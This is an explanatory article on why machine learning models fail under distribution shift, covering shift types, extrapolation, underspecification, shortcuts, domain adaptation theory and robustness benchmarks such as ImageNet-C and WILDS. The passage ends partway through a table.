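# How machine learning fails in unfamiliar conditions and how human improvisation differs

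## What counts as unfamiliar to a learned system

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that tells trucks from buses, engineers collect labeled pictures instead of writing out rules, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs mostly match the labels. Such systems now read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. They tend to work well on cases like their examples, but can fail badly when the camera, the place, the opponent or the task changes. Researchers call the range and frequency of situations behind the examples the *training distribution*, and a difference between those situations and the ones a system meets in use a *distribution shift*. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but they can sometimes improvise, which means making and carrying out a new course of action with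 what is at hand when no prepared one fits.

In an often-cited military example from 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at about 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

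This historical case rests on one official's remarks. Defense One doesn't report the number of test images, the program's score on the familiar view (only that it did well), or how the testers measured confidence. It calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the remarks don't show which change made the program do worse. In 2026 Air Force Times made the evidence sound stronger by placing the result in "real conditions", although Simpson had described a test.

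An analyst might call the second task the same job from another angle. Whether it is the same job for a learned program depends on how the program learned to recognise missiles.

### Training and the held-out test

Take a simpler system: a camera on a pole above a road, with software that gives each passing vehicle one of three labels, civilian car (pickups included), civilian truck or military vehicle. Write X for the picture and Y for the right label. Training starts from n pictures that people have already labelled. The model, f, is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, and a *loss* measures how bad its answer is for any one picture. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training changes the adjustable numbers so as to make the average loss small:

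(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the *empirical risk*. It stands in for the expected loss over every case the system might meet, weighted by how often each occurs, which nobody can compute (*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning). For the substitution to work, the sample must be large, and the training cases and later ones must be drawn independently from the same distribution (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*).

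A low average loss on the training pictures proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled pictures, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the pictures they held back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

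Suppose the engineers hold back 2,000 pictures at random and the model mislabels 60 of them. The estimated error rate is 3 percent, and chance in which pictures they drew will rarely shift that figure by more than a percentage point. But the estimate is this precise only for pictures taken under the same conditions. If the whole collection came from one camera in one dry summer, so did the test pictures, and a test set a hundred times larger would only make the estimate for dry summers more precise.

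Dive into Deep Learning describes a costly version of this mistake. A start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups with near-perfect accuracy because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Testing it on a random held-out portion of those samples would have confirmed the high score, but would not have shown how well it could tell sick older men from healthy ones.

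### How conditions can shift

Three probabilities help sort the ways a test like this can mislead. P(X) is how often each sort of picture turns up, P(Y) is how often each label is the right one, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is given the picture. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(X,Y), which is how often each picture and label occur together. P(X,Y) equals P(X) times P(Y|X), and also P(Y) times P(X|Y), where P(X|Y) describes what vehicles of a given type look like. Shifts are commonly named according to which of these factors changed.

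Autumn fog causes a *covariate shift* ("covariates" is the statistical term for inputs). P(X) changes because grey, low-contrast pictures that were rare in summer now arrive every morning. P(Y|X) stays the same because a truck in fog is still a truck. The model can still make mistakes because training fitted its answers only to the kinds of pictures in the training set. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons.

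Now suppose a quarry opens nearby, and trucks rise from a fifth of the traffic to half. This is a *label shift*: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not, because the trucks look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating case, since diseases cause symptoms, and a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. Ignoring military vehicles, suppose a blurred picture has features that are twice as common among trucks as among cars. When trucks are 20 percent of traffic, the odds that it shows a truck are 2 × 20/80, or one to two, so "car" is the better answer. At 50 percent, the odds are 2 × 50/50, or two to one, so "truck" is better. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, even though trucks look the same. The shift affects the classification of ambiguous pictures, while a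 sharp picture with features a thousand times more common among trucks gets the same answer under either mix.

In a *concept shift*, P(X) stays the same but the right answers change. Suppose every pickup in the training data was civilian, and a militia then starts carrying weapons in pickups, hidden under the kind of tarpaulins builders use. The camera delivers the same pictures as before, but the right label for some of them is now "military vehicle". *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models cope with change over time, describes this as identical inputs corresponding to different labels at different times. (If the gun is visible on the truck bed, the pictures change too, and the shift is mixed.) A pure concept shift can't be detected from the camera feed alone. In the textbook's extreme example, all cats become dogs overnight but the pictures stay the same, and no method that has only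 the pictures can detect the change. Detecting the shift in the pickup example would require information from another source, perhaps soldiers who search pickups at a checkpoint.

A vehicle for which the system has no label, such as an unmanned ground robot, is unfamiliar in a different way. Tamang and colleagues use the example of a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the labels it has, so it labels the fox a dog or a cat, and the robot a car, a truck or a military vehicle.

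Terms vary in this literature, so the formulas are safer guides than the names. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both new classes and changed meanings, while *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it for a change in P(Y) and ties it to unseen classes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues even found a paper that defined covariate shift by a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. As a general term, most researchers use *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for an input or situation that was absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Rare cases count because a model trained on a million pictures, ten of them snowy, has for practical purposes not been trained on snow. It is harder to state how far outside the distribution an input lies. *From Local Geometry* distinguishes near shifts from far ones, but uses the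 terms to describe difficulty, not measured distance.

Real changes often mix the types. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together because they considered it rarer than the others and, in 2012, impossible to solve. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that remedies built for either change alone fail under such compound shifts, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift is not enough for common tasks. Simpson's test looks like a compound case, because the new sensor and angle changed the images and the move from one missile to several may have changed what counted as a right answer.

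An adversary changes its behavior to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, whereas fog appears regardless of how well a detector handles it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give spam filtering and network intrusion as the standard cases. The adversary works around whatever the classifier has learned, and in doing so can introduce any kind of shift. A milder form of this problem can occur without an adversary. The textbook imagines a lender who favors applicants in Oxford shoes because they have repaid more often than applicants in trainers. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, without being any more likely to repay than before.

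Deliberate change also makes the test score unreliable, even without new kinds of pictures. Suppose most of the detector's 60 errors were pickups at dusk. The 3 percent figure then depends on pickups at dusk staying as uncommon as they were in the test set. A militia that discovers the weakness will travel in pickups at dusk, and the error rate on the vehicles that matter most can climb steeply even though every picture resembles something in the training data.

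### Brittleness, and three ways of coping

Defense One presented Simpson's recogniser as a case of "brittle AI" and took its definition from Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) says that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples, from systems of the late 2010s, are speech software that understands a New Yorker but not someone from Appalachia saying the same sentence, driverless cars that lose lane markings under partial snow, and a traffic sign that becomes unreadable behind a branch. Engineers commonly respond by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong. Cummings doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because each new sensor, and each new condition it encounters, requires another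 large body of data. Armed forces have more trouble collecting data than car makers do because, as Defense One points out, anyone can photograph pedestrians from every side, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) divides brittleness into two claims: that a component works very well within some bounds, and that it breaks readily once conditions exceed them. The paper also questions whether either claim is as simple as people make it sound. The opposite of brittleness is *graceful degradation*, a gradual loss of performance as conditions move away from the familiar. Imagine two vehicle detectors that both score 97 percent in clear air. As fog thickens, the first falls to 94, then 88, then 80, while the second holds at 96 and then drops to 40. A test using only pictures taken in clear air would not reveal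 this difference. It matters on the road because the first detector's operators have some chance of seeing errors build up before the output becomes useless, provided that somebody is checking. Engineers could measure how each detector degrades in advance if they knew which conditions to try, but the same paper observes that the range of inputs a system may encounter is often poorly understood.

Cummings's phrase "generalize or adapt" joins two abilities that are better kept apart, and Simpson's complaint about confidence concerns another one.

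- *Keeping performance*: the detector labels trucks in fog about as well as in sunshine, with nobody altering anything.
- *Noticing the change*: the detector, or software beside it, signals that this morning's pictures are unlike the training pictures, for instance by reporting low confidence or passing them to a person.
- *Adapting*: the system's behaviour changes after deployment in a way that restores performance, through retraining on foggy pictures, say, or a switch to a thermal camera.

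A system can have any of these without the others. A detector may recognise trucks in fog without containing any signal that fog is present. An alarm that goes off on the first grey morning does not make the labels any more accurate. Simpson's recogniser performed worse and gave no warning, and his remarks describe no attempt to adapt it.

The ability engineers want from the detector depends on the shift, and the demands can conflict. They want it to keep labelling trucks correctly in fog, but to give no label to the ground robot, because every label it can give is wrong. A detector tuned to reject whatever looks odd will reject foggy trucks along with robots, and one tuned to label objects however odd they look will give the robot a familiar label. Tamang and colleagues argue that designers should pursue generalisation and rejection together, and observe that earlier surveys treated the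 two kinds of shift separately.

When conditions drift slowly, as when a camera lens wears year by year, engineers can keep the existing model and give it a few more training steps on recent pictures. If the meaning of the labels changes abruptly, they may have to gather new labels and retrain from scratch. In either case, someone has to find out the right answers under the new conditions, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* adds that retraining takes power, memory and time that a system already in use may not have.

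## Why a rule learned from data stops working elsewhere

Retraining on fresh examples works because examples determine a model's answers. But when an input is unlike any of the examples, the answer depends on the kind of function the engineers chose, the random numbers from which training started, and any cue that happened to go with the right label. Researchers discuss these influences under the names extrapolation, underspecification and shortcut learning.

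### Extrapolation

Most current systems are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple units. A common unit, the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a small network with one input x, one layer of these units and one output, each unit contributes a line with a single bend, horizontal on one side and sloping on the other. The network adds these bent lines, so its output is a chain of straight pieces. With more inputs, the pieces become flat patches joined at their edges. For this reason, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts that neural networks, taken literally, are sophisticated curve fitters.

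Suppose engineers train such a network on the curve y = x², using only values of x between -1 and 1. The network learns to approximate the curve with short straight pieces. Near x = 1 the curve has a slope of about 2, so the last piece does too. Beyond 1 there are no examples, so training has no errors to reduce and nothing makes the line bend again. It continues from a height of 1 at a slope of about 2. At x = 3 the network gives about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it gives about 19 instead of 100. These figures are idealised, since a real network's final slope will differ a little from 2. A test on held-back points between -1 and 1 would still show an excellent fit.

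A network with a limited number of bends must run straight eventually, but the last bend could lie far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the straight stretch begins almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on various curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs along directions leading away from the origin, outside that range. The lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in every case. The team also proved a version of the result for an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Its slope in any direction approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers only that idealised case, but ordinary networks with different depths, widths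 and training settings behaved the same way in experiments.

Networks of this kind therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did much better on linear functions, where continuing in a straight line is correct, but the training data still had to cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to negative values, errors outside the training range became much larger, even though the true function was still linear. They compare this to a photograph collection that includes camels and green fields but shows camels only in deserts. The data don't determine what the network should output for a camel in a green field.

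Changing a network's units changes how its learned function continues beyond the training data. With units that square their input, a two-layer network extended the quadratic well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the squares produces higher powers. Graph neural networks, which work on networks of linked points such as road maps, can handle graphs larger than any in training if their designers build in the nonlinear steps the task needs. For shortest routes, one such step is taking the smallest of several distances. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on three tasks, including shortest paths and the motion of bodies under mutual forces. They add that identifying these steps takes knowledge of the task or a long search through possible designs. The engineer needs information about the unseen region that the training examples do not contain.

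A learned rule can also fail inside the range of its training data, where the data is sparse. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* shows a curve fitted to eleven noisy points from y = x². The fitted curve follows the true one closely where the points are dense but departs from it across a wide gap between two of them. A more flexible function, such as a deep network, could zigzag through that gap and still pass through every point.

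### Underspecification

Two networks that fit x² well between -1 and 1 should at least have similar slopes as they leave that range, because the curve fixes the slope near the edge. Image classifiers can differ far more outside their training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so they argue that a mismatch between training and use can't be the whole explanation for failures.

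The paper's simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Researchers can estimate this difference from the early case counts, but not β and D separately. In an invented example, a β of 0.3 and a D of 10 days give a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a β of 0.7 and a D of 2 days give 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but in the model about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5 percent with the second.

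In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. More case counts from the same early weeks would not have helped. Epidemiologists address the problem by using other information, such as how long patients shed virus and how often people meet.

The same thing happens in networks with millions of adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was nearly identical, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs,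 the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how its accuracy on pixelated ones would compare with that of other copies. Two copies picked at random disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs and on 51 percent of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Some of that increase comes from which objects ObjectNet includes, since the copies disagreed on about 25 percent of the ordinary photographs showing the same classes.

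A hospital or an army usually buys one model and sees one test score. In another experiment, researchers trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained it ten times, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training, then tested all ten versions on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. In two of the versions, confidence matched accuracy about equally well on every familiar camera, but on the new camera it matched markedly better in one than in the other. The new-camera set had only 287 pictures, but the researchers checked whether its size could explain the extra variation and judged that it probably could not (p = 0.007). In a case like Simpson's sensor change, a second recogniser trained on the same data might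 therefore have done noticeably better or worse than the one he described.

Simple models are affected too. In a third experiment, the group built 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, and each predictor used a different selection of stand-ins. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but these scores were only weakly related to their scores on people from other populations (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). This is probably because variants that occur together in one population may not in another.

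Underspecification also matters when an attacker chooses the conditions. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the random numbers used to build one network can triple its error by making the same small change to every input. That change hardly affects a second network with equal test accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers would have to find the weakness by trial and error.

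These experiments date from 2020, and evidence from later language models is more mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty training runs of language models and found that accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers had sudden jumps in loss during training. This suggests that training is stable, but the fifty ResNets also agreed on their standard test and differed only when conditions changed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assign to each next word. Larger models grew more alike late in training, but smaller ones did not. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones, as one would expect if scarce data leave more of the function undetermined.

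### Shortcuts

A random seed can also influence which cues a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues used different random seeds to train 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. A version might, for instance, rate "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Gender was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, and some versions relied on it much more than others.

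Training favours shortcuts partly because the loss counts only right and wrong answers, so a model that recognises trucks by the gravel behind them scores as well as one that recognises them by their shape. Training also proceeds in small steps, and a cue that a few adjustments can capture starts to reduce the loss early. Once that cue has removed most of the errors, little loss remains to push the model towards a more difficult one. Freeborn reports a common hypothesis that standard training methods favour simple solutions, which would help explain why networks flexible enough to memorise random labels still find real patterns when there are any. Such a bias can do harm when the simplest pattern in the data is a shortcut, such as the gravel behind the trucks.

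In an invented example, a road camera must tell trucks from cars, which are equally common. At the training site, trucks mostly use a gravel lane, so the background predicts the label 95 percent of the time. The vehicle's outline is often partly hidden, so it predicts the label only 85 percent of the time. The engineers then move the camera to a site where both kinds of vehicle use both lanes.

| Rule | Training site | New site, background uninformative | New site, lanes swapped |
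|---|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Go by shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |

On 1,000 training pictures the background rule makes 50 errors and the shape rule makes 150, so any procedure that picks the rule with the lower average error will pick the background. A held-out test from the same site will give the same result. Combining the cues does not help if their errors are independent. The background is right with odds of 19 to 1 and the shape with odds of less than 6 to 1, so the best combined rule for the training site follows the background whenever the two disagree. Adding pictures from the second site helps only if there are enough of them. If they make up a share q of the collection, the background rule scores 95 − 45q percent overall and stays ahead of the shape rule until q passes 22 percent. An opponent who learned of the rule could produce the results in the last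 column of the table by sending trucks down the paved lane and cars down the gravel one.

In this example, the wrong rule fits the training data best, so every seed would lead to the same fault. If both cues had been right 95 percent of the time, the data would not have favored either one, and the result could have varied from run to run, as it did with BERT. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between these cases and give a medical example of training data that favor the wrong rule. Winkler and colleagues had reported in 2019 that a classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they suspect. The marks carried real information, including judgments that doctors may have based on facts outside the picture, so the most accurate rule for the training pictures had to use them. That rule would lose this information in a clinic that uses the classifier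 before a doctor has judged the lesion, because the lesion would not yet be marked.

Two other studies made the problem widely known. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that networks could recognise which hospital system had taken an X-ray. Pneumonia was far more common in some hospital systems than in others, so an X-ray's origin was a clue to the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined, for example, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly identified the pictures by outline, while the networks mostly relied on texture.

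The networks in those studies are old, but robot software from 2026 has a similar fault. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested "vision-language-action" models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. A simulated arm had an apple, an orange, a mug, a Rubik's cube and a marker pen in front of it, and had to grasp the one named in the instruction. In the easiest setting, each object always lay within its own 4 by 6 centimetre patch of table, much as in a popular test of robot skills. SmolVLA, a compact model, grasped the right object in 90 of 100 trials. The researchers then enlarged the patches in steps and trained the model afresh each time. Its success rate fell to 42 and 48 percent in the two middle settings, and to 2 percent when the objects could lie anywhere on the table.

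Those figures show how much of the original 90 percent had depended on knowing roughly where each object would be. They don't measure a distribution shift, because each version was tested under the conditions it was trained in. A second experiment did change the conditions. Each object appeared in three of five places during training, and the test put it in the other two. Every object and every place was familiar, but the pairings were new, like a camel in a green field. Success dropped from 44 percent on familiar pairings to 0 on new ones. The hand finished within 5 centimetres of the named object in all trials with familiar pairings, but in only 2 percent of those with new ones. It still picked up some object in 31 percent of the trials with new pairings, so the arm could still grasp, but the instruction no longer guided it to the right place.

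Emukpere and colleagues also increased the number of demonstrations with fully random placement from 10,000 to 100,000, but SmolVLA did no better, and a larger model, π0.5, improved only from 4 to 6 percent. Longer training might have made the extra demonstrations more useful, which weakens this evidence against adding data. A default training run used 30,000 steps of 128 samples each, about 3.8 million samples in all, fewer than the roughly 5 million recorded moments in the larger set. With a single object on the table, and so no target to choose, success rose to 15 percent. The researchers conclude that choosing the target is the main difficulty, but 15 percent is low enough to suggest that the model also had trouble grasping at arbitrary positions. The study tested two models on one skill in simulation.

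Some training methods are meant to discourage shortcuts, but all of them need some information about which cues will still work in unfamiliar conditions. A mathematical result from learning theory helps explain why.

### What a guarantee would require

Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error a model can make in a new place. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts their results among the cornerstones of the field. For a rule h, chosen from the set H of all rules that the model could represent, the limit is

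error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

- **error_old(h)** is the rule's error rate under the training conditions, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.
- **½ d(old, new)** measures how different the inputs look to rules of this kind. Take any two rules in H and find how often they disagree with each other on old inputs, then how often they disagree on new ones. The term is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules can produce.
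- **λ** is the smallest combined error, old plus new, that any single rule in H can achieve. It is small only if some rule works well in both places.

Engineers can estimate the middle term from unlabelled pictures, because checking whether two rules disagree does not require the right answer. They cannot estimate λ without labels from the new place, and they usually assume it is small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns that this assumption "should not be ignored". If λ is large, no rule in the set does well in both places, and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that a classifier trained in the old place can then never be approximately correct in the new one.

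In the road camera example, suppose H contains only the background rule and the shape rule, their errors are independent, and the background is uninformative at the new site. The two rules disagree on 18.5 percent of pictures at the training site (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) and 50 percent at the new site, so the middle term is 31.5 points. The shape rule has the smallest combined error across the two sites, so λ is 15 + 15 = 30 points. The limit on error at the new site is therefore 5 + 31.5 + 30 = 66.5 percent for the background rule, whose actual error there is 50 percent, and 15 + 31.5 + 30 = 76.5 percent for the shape rule, whose actual error there is 15 percent.

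Both limits hold, but the rule that does better at the new site has the higher limit. Only the first term, the error at the old site, depends on which rule the engineers pick, so the rule with the lowest limit is the one with the lowest error at the old site. The inequality can be used to explain why a move is risky, but not to identify which rule will work at the new site.

A popular response is to train a network so that its internal description of a picture looks the same whichever site the picture came from. This shrinks the middle term, but it also changes λ and can increase it. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a test in which the best achievable joint error was much higher on descriptions trained this way than on those from an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. Roughly speaking, training that removes the differences between sites can also remove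 some of the differences between trucks and cars.

Every learning method needs some assumption about how the new site relates to the training data. Suppose a picture from the new site resembles nothing in the training data, and two possible worlds agree on every training example but differ on whether the vehicle in that picture is a truck or a car. The same training data produce the same model, which gives the same answer in both worlds and is therefore wrong in one of them. If every picture at the new site is like this, then for any model there is a possible world in which it is wrong about all of them. Unlabelled pictures from the new site do not help, because they can be the same in both worlds. In the practical case of the pickup trucks with hidden weapons, the pictures stay the same, so the middle term is zero and only λ increases.

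Any guarantee that a model will work in new conditions therefore has to assume that some possible changes won't occur. We can assume that labels stay the same, so that a truck in fog is still a truck, but the model still needs a basis for labelling pictures unlike any it trained on. That basis might be overlap between the old and new pictures, or knowledge of the function's form, as with the straight lines of Xu and colleagues. Tamang and colleagues list the assumptions behind different families of methods. Transfer learning requires a related new domain and some labels from it, while domain adaptation needs unlabelled examples from the new domain and some overlap with the old data. Domain generalisation has no access to the new data, so any link between old and new conditions has to come from the training data and the design of the method.

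### Do learned models only interpolate?

Many people sum up these failures by saying that neural networks merely interpolate, meaning that they fill in between their examples and cannot go beyond them. Stadelmann describes AI as "cleverly interpolating between pre-recorded behaviour samples". Freeborn recounts a small demonstration from 2018, in which the psychologist Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a three-layer network to return whatever number it received. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

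In that example, whether an odd number lies between the training numbers depends on how the network receives it. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But if the network receives numbers as binary digits, the last digit was always 0 in training and is 1 in every odd number. The odd numbers therefore lie outside the training data in one direction, which is the same gap that made linear extrapolation fail for Xu and colleagues.

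The usual way to make "between" precise is the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For three points on a page, it is the triangle they form. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that, by this definition, learned models hardly ever interpolate. Shrinking a disc's radius by 5 percent leaves 90 percent of its area, but shrinking the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by 5 percent leaves only about 0.6 percent of its volume. Nearly all points in such a ball therefore lie close to its surface, where the training points seldom enclose them. For data spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, it takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples to enclose a typical new one, or some 11 trillion when d is 100. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the data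 set used in the study had about a million training pictures.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a network interpolates in the more compact description it computes from the pixels. They took the 512 numbers that a trained ResNet-18 computes for each picture and kept only 30, picked at random. Even then, just 1 percent of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. Image classifiers do well on such test pictures, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes a model fail. A picture outside the hull is not necessarily unfamiliar in any practical sense. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which found every test image outside the hull, calls the extent of this extrapolation "significant yet limited".

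François Chollet, an AI researcher, had proposed another meaning of "between". Pictures of a truck driving past a camera contain many thousands of pixel values, but they differ mainly in the truck's position, so they lie along a curved path through the space of all possible pictures. Mathematicians call such a path, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a *manifold*. A picture of the truck halfway along the road lies between the others on this path, whereas an average of their pixels would show several faint trucks. On Chollet's account, a network learns to flatten the curved surface on which natural pictures lie, and then interpolates along it. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most successful predictions lie outside the convex hull but close to the manifold. He also thinks networks are likely to be poor at going beyond the manifold.

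This reconciles the findings, but it makes the original claim harder to test. Nobody can draw the manifold of all road scenes, and if we decide after the test that the successes lay on it and the failures lay off it, the claim predicts nothing. It can still be informative when used with independent measurements. The robot's new pairings of objects and places, for instance, were defined before the test, and most people would have said they lay between the familiar ones, yet the model failed on them. The graph networks of Xu and colleagues worked on graphs larger than any they had trained on, which most people would call going beyond the data. Predictions based on position alone would have been wrong in both cases. The results depended on whether the structure that the network had learned, or that its designers had built in, still applied.

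Some recent work still makes the strong version of the claim. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that large language models cannot produce valid scientific data for tasks beyond a formal boundary. A task is beyond this boundary if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, involves causal structures absent from those data, or depends on information from after the training period. The last two conditions are real obstacles, but the first is much too broad when the data have many dimensions, because it also covers nearly every task on which learned models do well.

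*Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports a small test in which a language model made correct predictions far outside the range of the points it had been shown. The model saw some points from a bell-shaped curve at small values of x and had to predict the curve at very large ones. In all three cases tried, it gave values close to zero, whereas the simple networks of Xu and colleagues would have continued in a straight line. But bell curves are common in the text on which language models train, so the model may have recognised the shape and recalled how it ends, rather than working out the rule from the points. To find out, researchers would need to test it on a rule that it could not have met in training.

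## How far performance falls outside the training data

To measure how much worse a model does in unfamiliar conditions, researchers need correctly labeled test cases that differ from the training data in a known way. Many start from ImageNet and either damage its test pictures or collect new ones. Others use data from working hospitals, cameras or satellites and leave some locations out of the training set for testing.

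### Damaged pictures and new ones

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's standard test photographs. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles damage it was not trained on.

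Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the *mean corruption error*. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. On clean pictures ResNet-50 made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet (an error rate of 23.9 percent against 43.5), so its advantage was smaller on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compare how much each network's error rate rises above its clean level. By that measure, the ResNets were slightly less robust than AlexNet, even though they were more accurate overall.

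A second team, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), tried to build a new ImageNet test with no shift from the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they collected other pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo site that had supplied the original ones, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the resulting set of 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2, usually by 10 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

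Chance could explain only about one percentage point of this drop. Overuse of the old test set did not seem to explain the rest. Researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on it, so the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the pictures in the two sets. When the team kept only the easiest of its candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old set. A small difference in how people select photographs had apparently reduced accuracy by about as much as several years of research had raised it. ObjectNet, on which the fifty ResNets disagreed so often, deliberately changes the pictures much more.

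### Data from hospitals, farms and satellites

A model that copes with added noise can still fail on data from a new hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten data sets in which the shift between training and test data comes from a real application. The table shows six of them, with scores for models trained in the standard way.

| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
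|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find wheat heads in field photographs | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
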